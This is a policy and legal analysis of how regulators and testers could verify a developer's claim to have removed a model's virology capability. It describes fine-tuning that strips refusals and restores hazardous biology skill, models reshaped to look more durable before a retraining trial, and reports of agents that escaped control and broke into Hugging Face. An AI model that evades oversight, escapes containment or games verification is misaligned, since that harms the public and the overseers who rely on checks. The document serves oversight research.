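| Version without safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic models, 2025; GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | A biology score that refusals do not distort |
| Details of safeguards | Filter scores and safety-monitor reasoning, 2025 | Little, since filters are separate from the weights |
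| Fine-tuning | None found | A retraining trial |
| Weights | None found | A retraining trial of any design; a fingerprint to compare with the servers |
| Training data | None found | A search for protocols that the filter missed |

The table covers leading commercial models tested under these agreements. Testers may have had more access than either side has disclosed, but the access in the known examples falls just short of what is needed to verify a durability claim. Testing the virology model without its refusals would not show whether the developer had filtered out the knowledge or only suppressed it.

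### No known test of a removal claim

No public report by either institute appears to examine a developer's claim that filtering or unlearning removed an ability. CAISI has stopped publishing and the August framework is secret, so such a claim could have been tested without the public knowing.

UK AISI has done related research. Its staff took part in the *Deep Ignorance* study of data filtering, contributed attacks to Che and colleagues' tests of unlearned models, and helped run the auditing game on sandbagging. In each project, the researchers used open models or models they had built themselves, and could retrain them freely. The institute therefore has people who know how to run the right experiment on the virology model, but no developer has let it run that experiment on a commercial model and publish the result.

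One reason may be that the institutes have mainly looked for dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards, rather than checking whether abilities have been removed. If a developer says its model cannot help with virology, a testing team with only a few days has a reason to test something else, unless the team suspects that the claim is false.

### The request to test in America first

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, none of which UK AISI had received in advance. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold the models back until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier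 model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) gives a more practical reason: officials wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models.

That reason makes some sense for a model that is good at hacking. A government might want a few weeks to fix its own networks before anyone else, even an ally, studies the model's methods. It makes less sense once the developer is selling the model to the public, as both companies were by the time the request became public. UK AISI could presumably buy access like any other customer, but that version would have safeguards.

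On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. A Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), adds that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

For about three weeks, UK AISI lost early access to the newest models of two leading developers because of a request from a foreign government. This did not require anyone to break an agreement or amend a law. British ministers could not insist on access because the institute had never had a right to it. By contrast, if the EU had issued an access decision, the companies could have been fined for refusing to comply in order to please the US government.

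### The American center's independence

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI, the US AI testing agency, to the White House. In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

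The center has also lacked stable leadership. Its director was dismissed in April, days after being hired, and a replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now the center's acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

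Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could change or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think a closer link to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could be right, but for a removal claim, the halt in publication matters more than whom the center reports to. Suppose CAISSI retrained the virology model and restored its ability in an afternoon. If the center did not publish the result, hospitals and software companies would keep relying on the developer's announcement, and state officials would have no reason to investigate it.

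The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency sets national standards, crash-tests vehicles and publishes the data, so anyone can see how a car performed without the carmaker's permission.

### What developers control

A developer can set the scope of testing on its model. The virology developer could invite UK AISI to ask its model biology questions, refuse to let the institute retrain the model, and then announce that UK AISI had tested it. The announcement would be true, but readers would probably take it as support for the whole removal claim, including the untested part about durability.

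The developer also decides when testers get access. UK AISI, for example, had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A delay can prevent testing as effectively as a refusal, because testers who receive a model two days before launch can do little before customers start using it.

A refusal tells outsiders something, though not much. Take the earlier estimate that a removal claim has a 70% chance of being true, and suppose that developers with true claims agree to a retraining trial 60% of the time, while those with false claims agree 20% of the time. These figures are invented. After a refusal, the probability that the claim is true becomes

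(0.70 × 0.40) / (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

Even if the developer refuses testing, the claim is slightly more likely to be true than false, because honest developers also refuse, for example to protect trade secrets or meet a launch date. If the developer agrees, the probability that the claim is true rises to about 88% before any testing.

Outsiders can draw these conclusions only if they hear about the refusal, and usually they don't. The public learned from a news report, not from the institute or the companies, that UK AISI had missed the September models. California requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but not which requests the developers refused.

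Control over publication varies. UK AISI itself published its GPT-6 Astra results, which were unfavorable to OpenAI's model. The fullest descriptions of the 2025 tests came from the two companies, which chose what to include. Since most of the agreements' terms are not public, it is hard to know whether an institute could publish a finding that a developer wanted to suppress. An institute that did so might also lose access to the developer's next model.

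The Congressional Research Service lists three gaps that could weaken the American framework: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short. All three apply to removal claims, and the definition of covered models already excludes most of these claims because it depends on hacking ability.

### The case for voluntary testing

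One argument for voluntary testing is speed. The European Commission needs a formal decision before it can evaluate a model, whereas a developer can give UK AISI a login the same day. Voluntary testers can also see models before release, while it remains disputed whether the EU's powers cover models still in testing. An early test would be the most useful kind for the virology developer, because the developer could still add safeguards or correct its announcement before anyone relied on either.

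Trust may also produce deeper access than a legal order would. A company usually has lawyers read a formal demand closely and supplies only what it specifies. Under the voluntary arrangements of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic provided prototypes and internal documents that an outside official might not have known to ask for. Engineers on both sides could talk freely about what had gone wrong. OpenAI reported that it fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent within one business day of learning of them from CAISI.

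Government testers have knowledge that private evaluators seldom have. Some have security clearances and can design tests around real threats, and a government institute can keep dangerous biology questions from companies. A developer may be more willing to show hazardous material to a government team than to a contractor that also works for its competitors.

These advantages are strongest when the developer wants to know the result. A company gains when a tester finds a flaw in its safeguards that it can fix before criminals find it, but it gains much less from learning that its unlearning does not last, particularly after it has announced the removal and saved money by dropping other protections. The examples of deep access all come from work on safeguards and dangerous abilities, where the company's interests and the testers' largely coincided, so they are weak evidence that a developer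 would open its training data to someone trying to disprove its claim to have removed a capability.

Developers can still face government pressure when testing is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The government is also a large customer, and the Washington Examiner reports that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over limits on military use. On October 9, 10 days after the companies signed a nonbinding accord, the task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A developer might well decide that refusing a federal request is unwise. But this pressure follows the government's priorities, which so far have been hacking and military use, and developers cannot know in advance what they must provide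 or how to contest a demand.

Voluntary tests can still support compulsory ones. If UK AISI sent the virology developer a report on its biology tests, the European Commission could request that report from the developer under Article 91. The developer might object that it had promised the British government confidentiality, and no court has ruled on such a conflict. The Commission's August questions already covered outside evaluation, so it has reason to ask for such reports by name.

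## Investigative powers, pending bills and constitutional limits

American officials who doubt a removal claim don't need the developer's permission to test the model. State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the courts can compel companies to produce evidence under laws that mostly predate AI. Documents are easy to obtain under these laws, and training data has sometimes been obtained, but nobody appears to have used one to get a leading commercial model's weights or to retrain the model.

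| Power | What triggers it | What it can obtain | Does it reach weights or the training corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general's subpoena | A possible breach of state law | Documents, written answers, testimony | Arguably, as stored records; no known example |
| FTC demand | A possible unfair or deceptive practice | Documents, written answers, testimony, objects | Arguably; no known example |
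| Defense Production Act, section 705 | A need for information to administer the Act | Reports, records, testimony, inspection of premises and property | The wording is broad enough; no known example |
| Court-ordered discovery | A lawsuit to which the evidence is relevant | Documents, testimony, and the right to test or sample | Copyright plaintiffs have searched a corpus; weights are possible |

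### Subpoenas from state attorneys general

Every US state has a law against deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can generally issue subpoenas to investigate a possible breach without proof that one occurred. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency may investigate just because it wants assurance that a company is obeying the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. State courts apply similar tests, which an attorney general could probably meet by pointing to the virology developer's announcement and its unexplained score.

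OpenAI received several state subpoenas in 2026. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served one on June 12 on behalf of 42 states. Hoodline (2026) reports that investigators wanted product road maps and material on testing. Alabama announced its own subpoena in August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

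The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, none of which mentions weights or training data. One is for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model involved in the attack, and Alabama could argue that this covers both weights and training data. But the instructions specify page images on a CD, DVD or hard drive, a format suited to emails and memos. A 2-terabyte file of weights would fit on a hard drive, but state officials would need powerful computers and specialist staff to learn anything from it.

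Other parts of the subpoena would be more useful in the virology case. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when, how and why. The people who compile the response must also sign an affidavit. Under the same terms, if the virology developer said it had deleted its filter logs in 2027, it would also have to say who deleted them, how and why.

Alabama also asked OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. In the virology case, a similar question about filtering could lead investigators to an engineer who knew the filter had never run. It could also discourage employees from putting concerns in writing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena defines OpenAI to include six named companies and their board members, so it also covers board records.

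California has a more direct tool in section 17508 of its Business and Professions Code, which lets the attorney general ask a company for the evidence behind a factual advertising claim made to consumers in the state. If the company provides none, the attorney general can seek a court order to stop or change the claim. The virology developer could respond with its test score and a description of the filter. The attorney general would then learn what the developer relied on, but nobody would be able to repeat the work.

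### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The developer could therefore break the rule with a true statement, for example by publishing a score of 26% without disclosing that refusals explained it.

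A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product when it makes the claim. The FTC can therefore win a case over a capability-removal claim by showing that the developer lacked adequate evidence, even if nobody proves that the model can help with virology. Under the California and New York AI laws, by contrast, the attorney general must show that a statement was false or misleading.

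The amount of evidence needed depends partly on the harm a false claim could cause, the cost of testing the claim, and what specialists consider necessary. A false claim to have removed a biological weapons capability could be disastrous, and a retraining trial costs little compared with training a commercial model. Specialists have known since at least 2024 that a model can score low after unlearning and still have recoverable knowledge. A developer would have a weak defense if it announced a lasting removal without trying to reverse it.

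The FTC has already applied this rule to claims about what AI can do. In 2025, it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general text. A removal claim is harder to check, because the FTC would need specialists to test whether the ability is gone and whether retraining brings it back.

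The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena but can also require written reports. Separately, section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions for a general study without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. The FTC used section 6(b) in September 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots. In an earlier investigation, it sent OpenAI detailed questions about the sources of its training data.

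Either power could compel the developer to produce the virology filter's code and test records. The FTC can also demand "tangible things", which might include a drive containing the weights, but the developer could object that existing records are enough. If a company refuses a demand, the FTC must ask a federal court to order compliance.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can for later breaches of an FTC order. Enforcement also depends on political priorities. In December 2025, the FTC canceled an earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr, which it considered an undue burden on innovation. Concern about hacking has since shifted those priorities. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports in autumn 2026 that the FTC would probably escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other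 developers.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the government demand reports and records, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's premises and property. On paper, this is the broadest of the general powers, since "property" could cover weights and a stored corpus. Willful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

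President Joe Biden used the Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They had to report on their training, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. The government would have received the virology developer's test results, but the order did not require developers to hand over weights or let officials repeat the tests.

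The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024 but had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Critics had argued that the Act was meant for managing defense supplies, not for supervising a commercial technology in peacetime. Section 705 gives that objection some support because it covers only information needed to enforce or administer the Act. The government could answer that it must understand what AI models can do before it can plan for their use in defense or for attacks that involve them.

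In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models. The threat relied on parts of the Act other than section 705, because the Pentagon wanted a product rather than evidence. No demand for a developer's filtering records under section 705 appears to be public. Most of the Act, including section 705, expires unless Congress renews it, so any new demand could be made only while that authority is in force.

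### California's lawsuit and court-ordered discovery

California's dispute with OpenAI shows how a company can limit what investigators learn from a subpoena. The state served an investigative subpoena on September 30, 2026, and sued on November 16. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general.

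Even so, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A developer's public account of a filter could be just as incomplete.

A lawsuit gives the state access to discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. In California's courts, a plaintiff can generally demand evidence 10 days after serving the lawsuit, and the defendant normally has 30 days to respond. The plaintiff can ask to inspect, copy, "test, or sample" property and electronic records. Federal Rule 34 also allows both testing and sampling. Because discovery covers testing, it provides a better basis for a retraining trial than a subpoena for documents does. A judge can limit excessive demands,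 order compliance and punish a refusal, in extreme cases by ruling against the company.

In the OpenAI case, California could seek the agents' activity logs, monitoring settings and internal warnings. It might even ask to test the experimental models, since it alleges that OpenAI knew they were dangerous. It would struggle to justify a search of the training corpus, because the case concerns how OpenAI contained its agents, not what it removed from their training data. If California instead sued the virology developer over its announcement, the corpus would be central to the case.

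Plaintiffs in copyright cases have been able to inspect training data. OpenAI let representatives of authors who had sued it examine the data on a secured computer without internet access. In the New York Times's case, the newspaper's side had spent more than 150 hours searching training data on machines provided by OpenAI when the company's engineers erased some of the search results in November 2024. An expert looking for virology protocols could work similarly, but should keep separate copies of the results.

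Courts can also order very large disclosures. In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to give news organizations 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In a letter to the judge quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI objected that this would let any plaintiff demand such records "without first narrowing for relevance". The court upheld the order, with identifying details removed from the conversations. Size alone would therefore not protect a training corpus from disclosure, though the virology developer could offer a targeted search as a less intrusive alternative.

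Discovery helps only plaintiffs whose lawsuits survive the early stages. A hospital that bought the virology model might sue for misrepresentation, but a court would probably dismiss the case if the hospital only suspected that the claim was false. API tests in which the model gave detailed virology advice would provide a factual basis. The hospital would have more difficulty showing that the ability could return after retraining, because it might need access to the weights. An attorney general could use a subpoena to investigate before suing.

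Trials and discovery disputes can take years, and judges often restrict who can see trade secrets. The hospital's expert might restore the model's ability but be unable to tell other customers. A settlement could keep the result secret permanently.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each OpenAI defendant under its unfair competition law, Xinhua reports. The total could exceed the $1 million maximum in the state's AI law, because California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement. In 2022, an appeals court approved a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. If a court counted 10,000 customers who read the virology announcement, the penalty could reach $25 million.

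### British powers over misleading claims

UK AISI has no power to compel a test, but other British regulators can demand information for narrower purposes. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces the rules against misleading consumers, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. It could require the virology developer to provide the evidence behind a claim in consumer advertising. That power would be much harder to use if the developer sold its model only to laboratories and software companies.

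Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from online services covered by the Online Safety Act 2023 and require some tests and demonstrations. These powers might cover a chatbot that searches the web or is part of a social network, but only to check whether the service meets its duties on illegal content and children's safety. The Information Commissioner's Office can inspect how a company handles personal data, which could include a training corpus, but whether the corpus contains a virology paper is not normally a privacy matter. None of the three has a general power to verify that a developer removed a hazardous capability.

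### The bills before Congress

Three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. As of early December 2026, none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and conclude that the SAFE AI Act is the strongest.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Main control |
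|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards and power to block release |

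Only the SAFE AI Act draft would have government officials test models directly. They would test a model before its developer used it internally or released it, which avoids the EU dispute over models still in testing. An evaluator inside the virology company could also learn about the filter from the engineers who built it. But being on site does not necessarily give an evaluator the right to open the corpus or retrain the weights, so a final bill should grant both rights explicitly.

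The draft's timetable is a serious weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, officials might not begin routine testing until July 2028.

The MONITOR Act would let a regulator hold uncertainty about a capability removal against the developer. Under a subpoena or a false-statement law, officials have to find evidence against a claim the developer has already published. If the developer needed approval before release, a regulator that doubted the removal could withhold approval until it saw a retraining trial. The outcome would depend on whether the regulator asked for the trial and how thoroughly the independent organization ran it.

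The revised FRONTIER Act follows a version introduced in July as H.R. 9925, which is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The July version would create an under secretary of commerce to license and oversee the independent verifiers. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on verifiers and on minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Those requirements could include a retraining trial for any developer that relied on a removal claim.

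That version's definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk. A retraining trial that restored the virology ability would not normally qualify, just as it would not under the state laws. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report annually on whether verifiers remained independent of developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. These reports would address a weakness in the Illinois audit law, though an annual report on the industry might miss one auditor's dependence on one client.

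Congressional sponsors have become less willing to override state laws. In June, Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue alongside federal testing.

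Another pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is clearer about access to training data and weights. Introduced in the Senate in 2025, it would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data, weights and architecture details on request. A developer that did not participate would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would begin within 90 days of enactment.

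If Congress passed that bill, officials could compare the virology filter with the corpus, search for protocols the filter missed and retrain the model. They would still have to check the developer's servers to test the identity claim. Gathering the weights of every leading model in one department would also create a valuable target for spies.

### Whether a demand for access is an unlawful search

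The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as people from unreasonable searches. A developer could use *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) to challenge a new access law as follows:

1. Making a company open its records or systems to officials is a search.
2. Before officials search a business without a warrant, they must normally give it a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand.
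3. The exception for "closely regulated" industries does not cover AI.
4. A law that punishes a developer for refusing immediate access, with no chance of review, is therefore unconstitutional.

*Patel* concerned a Los Angeles rule requiring hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed without first having a chance to ask a judge whether the demand was lawful. The Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4. It said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

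The third premise is the most open to dispute. Congress could argue that advanced AI is more like mining than hotels because a failure could kill many people. But danger alone is not enough, and the first state laws on frontier AI took effect only in 2026. A licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act might eventually make AI a closely regulated industry, but a court might not let Congress use that exception to defend the same law that created it.

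A legislature can avoid most of this argument by letting developers challenge a demand before they comply, as they already can with subpoenas and FTC demands. The reviewer does not need to find probable cause that the company broke the law, so this protection need not block a reasonable request. But a challenge can cause delay, which a developer could use to prepare its systems. An order to preserve the filter logs and current weights during the challenge would reduce that problem.

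Permanent evaluators inside a company raise a harder question, because nobody can review each document or test in advance. The SAFE AI Act would be easier to defend if it specified which systems evaluators could enter and for what purpose, and required a judge or independent official to settle disputes quickly.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides to get them approved, and objected when Congress later allowed the agency to disclose the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

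A developer would argue that its filter, corpus and weights are secrets that state law treats as property, that disclosing a secret destroys its value because the owner can no longer keep competitors from using it, and that the developer reasonably expected confidentiality. If all three premises hold, the government must pay the developer.

The outcome in *Monsanto* depended on the last premise. The Court found that disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because the law then guaranteed protection for data that companies marked as secret. It found no taking for data submitted after the law changed in 1978, since Monsanto knew the new terms and chose to seek approval anyway. By the same reasoning, a developer that trains a model after an access law takes effect would have a weaker takings claim than one that finished its model before then.

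Later cases weaken the government's position. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for farmers' property. The Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A government would argue that a model able to help with biological weapons is closer to a pesticide, but the virology developer would reply that it had removed that ability. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public.

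These cases mainly concern what the government does with a secret after obtaining it. If officials inspected the virology filter on the developer's premises and kept the details confidential, competitors would learn nothing and the secret would keep most of its value. Publishing the word list would reveal the secret to competitors and could destroy much of that value. Even then, the usual remedy is compensation afterward, so the objection may make disclosure expensive without preventing it.

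### Compelled speech and xAI's challenge

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. California later agreed not to enforce them.

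Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A law that requires a developer to publish information about its model compels speech.
2. Courts are lenient about factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial settings, but much stricter about compelled opinions on disputed subjects.
3. Describing what a developer considers hazardous, and how well it removed it, requires such an opinion.
4. The state could achieve its purpose with a less intrusive rule.

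Whether the third premise holds depends on the question a developer must answer. Whether the filter removed 8% of the documents is a matter of fact, as is the model's score after a stated retraining trial, but whether the model poses an acceptable risk is a matter of judgment. More precise questions about the filter and the tests give a law a better chance of surviving this objection, but they are also more likely to involve trade secrets.

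The virology developer would also have a weaker objection to a required disclosure if it had already advertised the removal. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and courts are most willing to accept a required disclosure when it corrects a potentially misleading advertisement. A rule that applied only to developers making removal claims would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring every developer to discuss biological weapons.

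xAI raised both the property and speech objections in December 2025, when it sued to block AB 2013, California's law on public summaries of training data. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without payment, force it to speak, and leave it guessing how much detail was enough. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had described its secrets too abstractly to show that the law would take them, and was not persuaded that it would probably win on speech.

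The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win with more specific evidence. AB 2013 also covers systems released since 2022, although California enacted it in 2024. For systems built before the law was enacted, xAI can argue under *Monsanto* that it had no notice of the disclosure terms when it built them. As of early December 2026, the law remains in force, and no court appears to have issued a final judgment on xAI's challenge.

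Confidential access avoids part of the speech objection, because a developer that hands over existing logs or lets officials query its model does not have to publish anything. Courts routinely enforce subpoenas for business records without treating each one as compelled speech. But confidentiality alone may not overcome the objection. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court ruled against another California law that made companies write reports on risks to children, even though the reports would go to officials rather than the public. The court objected to making companies form and express opinions about harmful content.

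An access law would therefore be safer if it required the virology developer to hand over its filter logs and let evaluators retrain the model, but left the opinion about risk to the evaluators. It might still face a speech objection if it made engineers write new software, such as a version of the model without refusals. Apple argued in 2016 that an order to write code to unlock an iPhone would compel speech, but the government withdrew its request before the court ruled.

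## Releasing the weights as a form of verification

A developer that publishes its model's weights avoids most disputes over access, because anyone can test the absence and durability claims. If two laboratories get different results, they can compare fingerprints to check that they tested the same file. But the process claim remains unproven unless the developer also publishes the training data and the filter.

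The hardware for these tests can be expensive. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs at least 217 gigabytes. Retraining a model usually takes considerably more memory than asking it questions.

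### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it did not say how much hazardous biosecurity material its pre-training filter had removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also roughly halved several biology datasets.

Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained the biology version on biology tasks and on using a web browser.

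On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the fine-tuning, it scored higher than human experts, so the zero was not evidence that the model lacked the ability.

The fine-tuned model was weaker at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it remained below expert level. It beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On automated tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training.

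Wallace and colleagues also checked whether halving the biology data had made a difference. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved that data. After training both models not to refuse, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

That result shows how little can be inferred about a model's abilities from a statement about filtering, but it does not show that filtering fails. Halving a dataset can leave many documents that state the same fact, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant documents. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the hazardous-content filter. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by the limits of the fine-tuned model and the existence of other open models that were nearly as capable,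 and did not claim that gpt-oss lacked biological knowledge.

### What outside reviewers and researchers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the study, unpublished details of the training data, and a one-hour question session. OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on finding errors in protocols and replaced a flawed test.

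The review was narrow. METR (2025) says it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could recommend only changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication and asked METR to remove one reference to an unpublished draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR's main remaining concern was the definition of "High". OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them or explain why it chose them. An outsider can therefore repeat the biology tests on gpt-oss but cannot check OpenAI's conclusion that the scores were low enough.

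OpenAI sensibly kept the fine-tuned weights private. Outsiders can run their own version of the experiment on the released model, but few could match OpenAI's budget for it, which was at least twice the cost of the computing contract for all of O'Brien and colleagues' pre-training. If a university team with a few thousand dollars fails to restore an ability in a large model, that is weak evidence that the removal will last.

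Within weeks of the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell, fine-tuned the smaller model to continue text with far fewer refusals, and it recited passages from some copyrighted books. But if the model failed to recite a virology protocol, that would not show that the filter had removed the protocol from the training data.

No outside study appears to have measured the effect of OpenAI's biology filter. The best comparison would be with a copy of gpt-oss trained without the filter, but OpenAI has not released one.

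### Independent tests of filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues did publish such comparison models. Their *Deep Ignorance* release includes an unfiltered model, models trained with filters of different strengths, and checkpoints from before the final phase of pre-training. Other researchers can therefore test the reported advantage of filtering without spending hundreds of thousands of dollars retraining the models.

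One such test, reported in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), challenges the original conclusion. Different sets of weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds, so the researchers rewrote the filtered model in a faster-learning form and fine-tuned it on hazardous-biology questions.

| Model after the same short fine-tuning | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
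|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, faster-learning form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower-learning form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to retraining, but their held-out results support a weaker conclusion. Rewriting the filtered model closed about 60% of the gap with the unfiltered model, leaving six percentage points. They ran each test only three times and used 293 updates, compared with O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000. An attacker might also be able to make the unfiltered model learn faster than it does in its original form.

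The last row of the table shows a more serious problem for verification. The researchers made an unfiltered model look slightly more durable than the filtered one without removing any knowledge, and a developer could do the same before a retraining trial. A tester with the weights can try other forms of the model, but a tester using a fine-tuning interface would have to rely on the developer to try them.

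Rosati and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why proving that information is absent from a model does not prove that it will stay absent. They construct a simple model whose internal representation contains no information about the correct answers, but which learns the task in one training update. Even a model that met Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal could therefore quickly relearn the facts.

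The developers of Evo 2, an open biology model, trained it on genetic sequences but excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the model on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on related ones it had not seen. For close relatives, less than an hour of fine-tuning on one high-end chip made its predictions as good as those for harmless sequences from its original training data. For more distant relatives, much longer fine-tuning improved its predictions only slightly or not at all.

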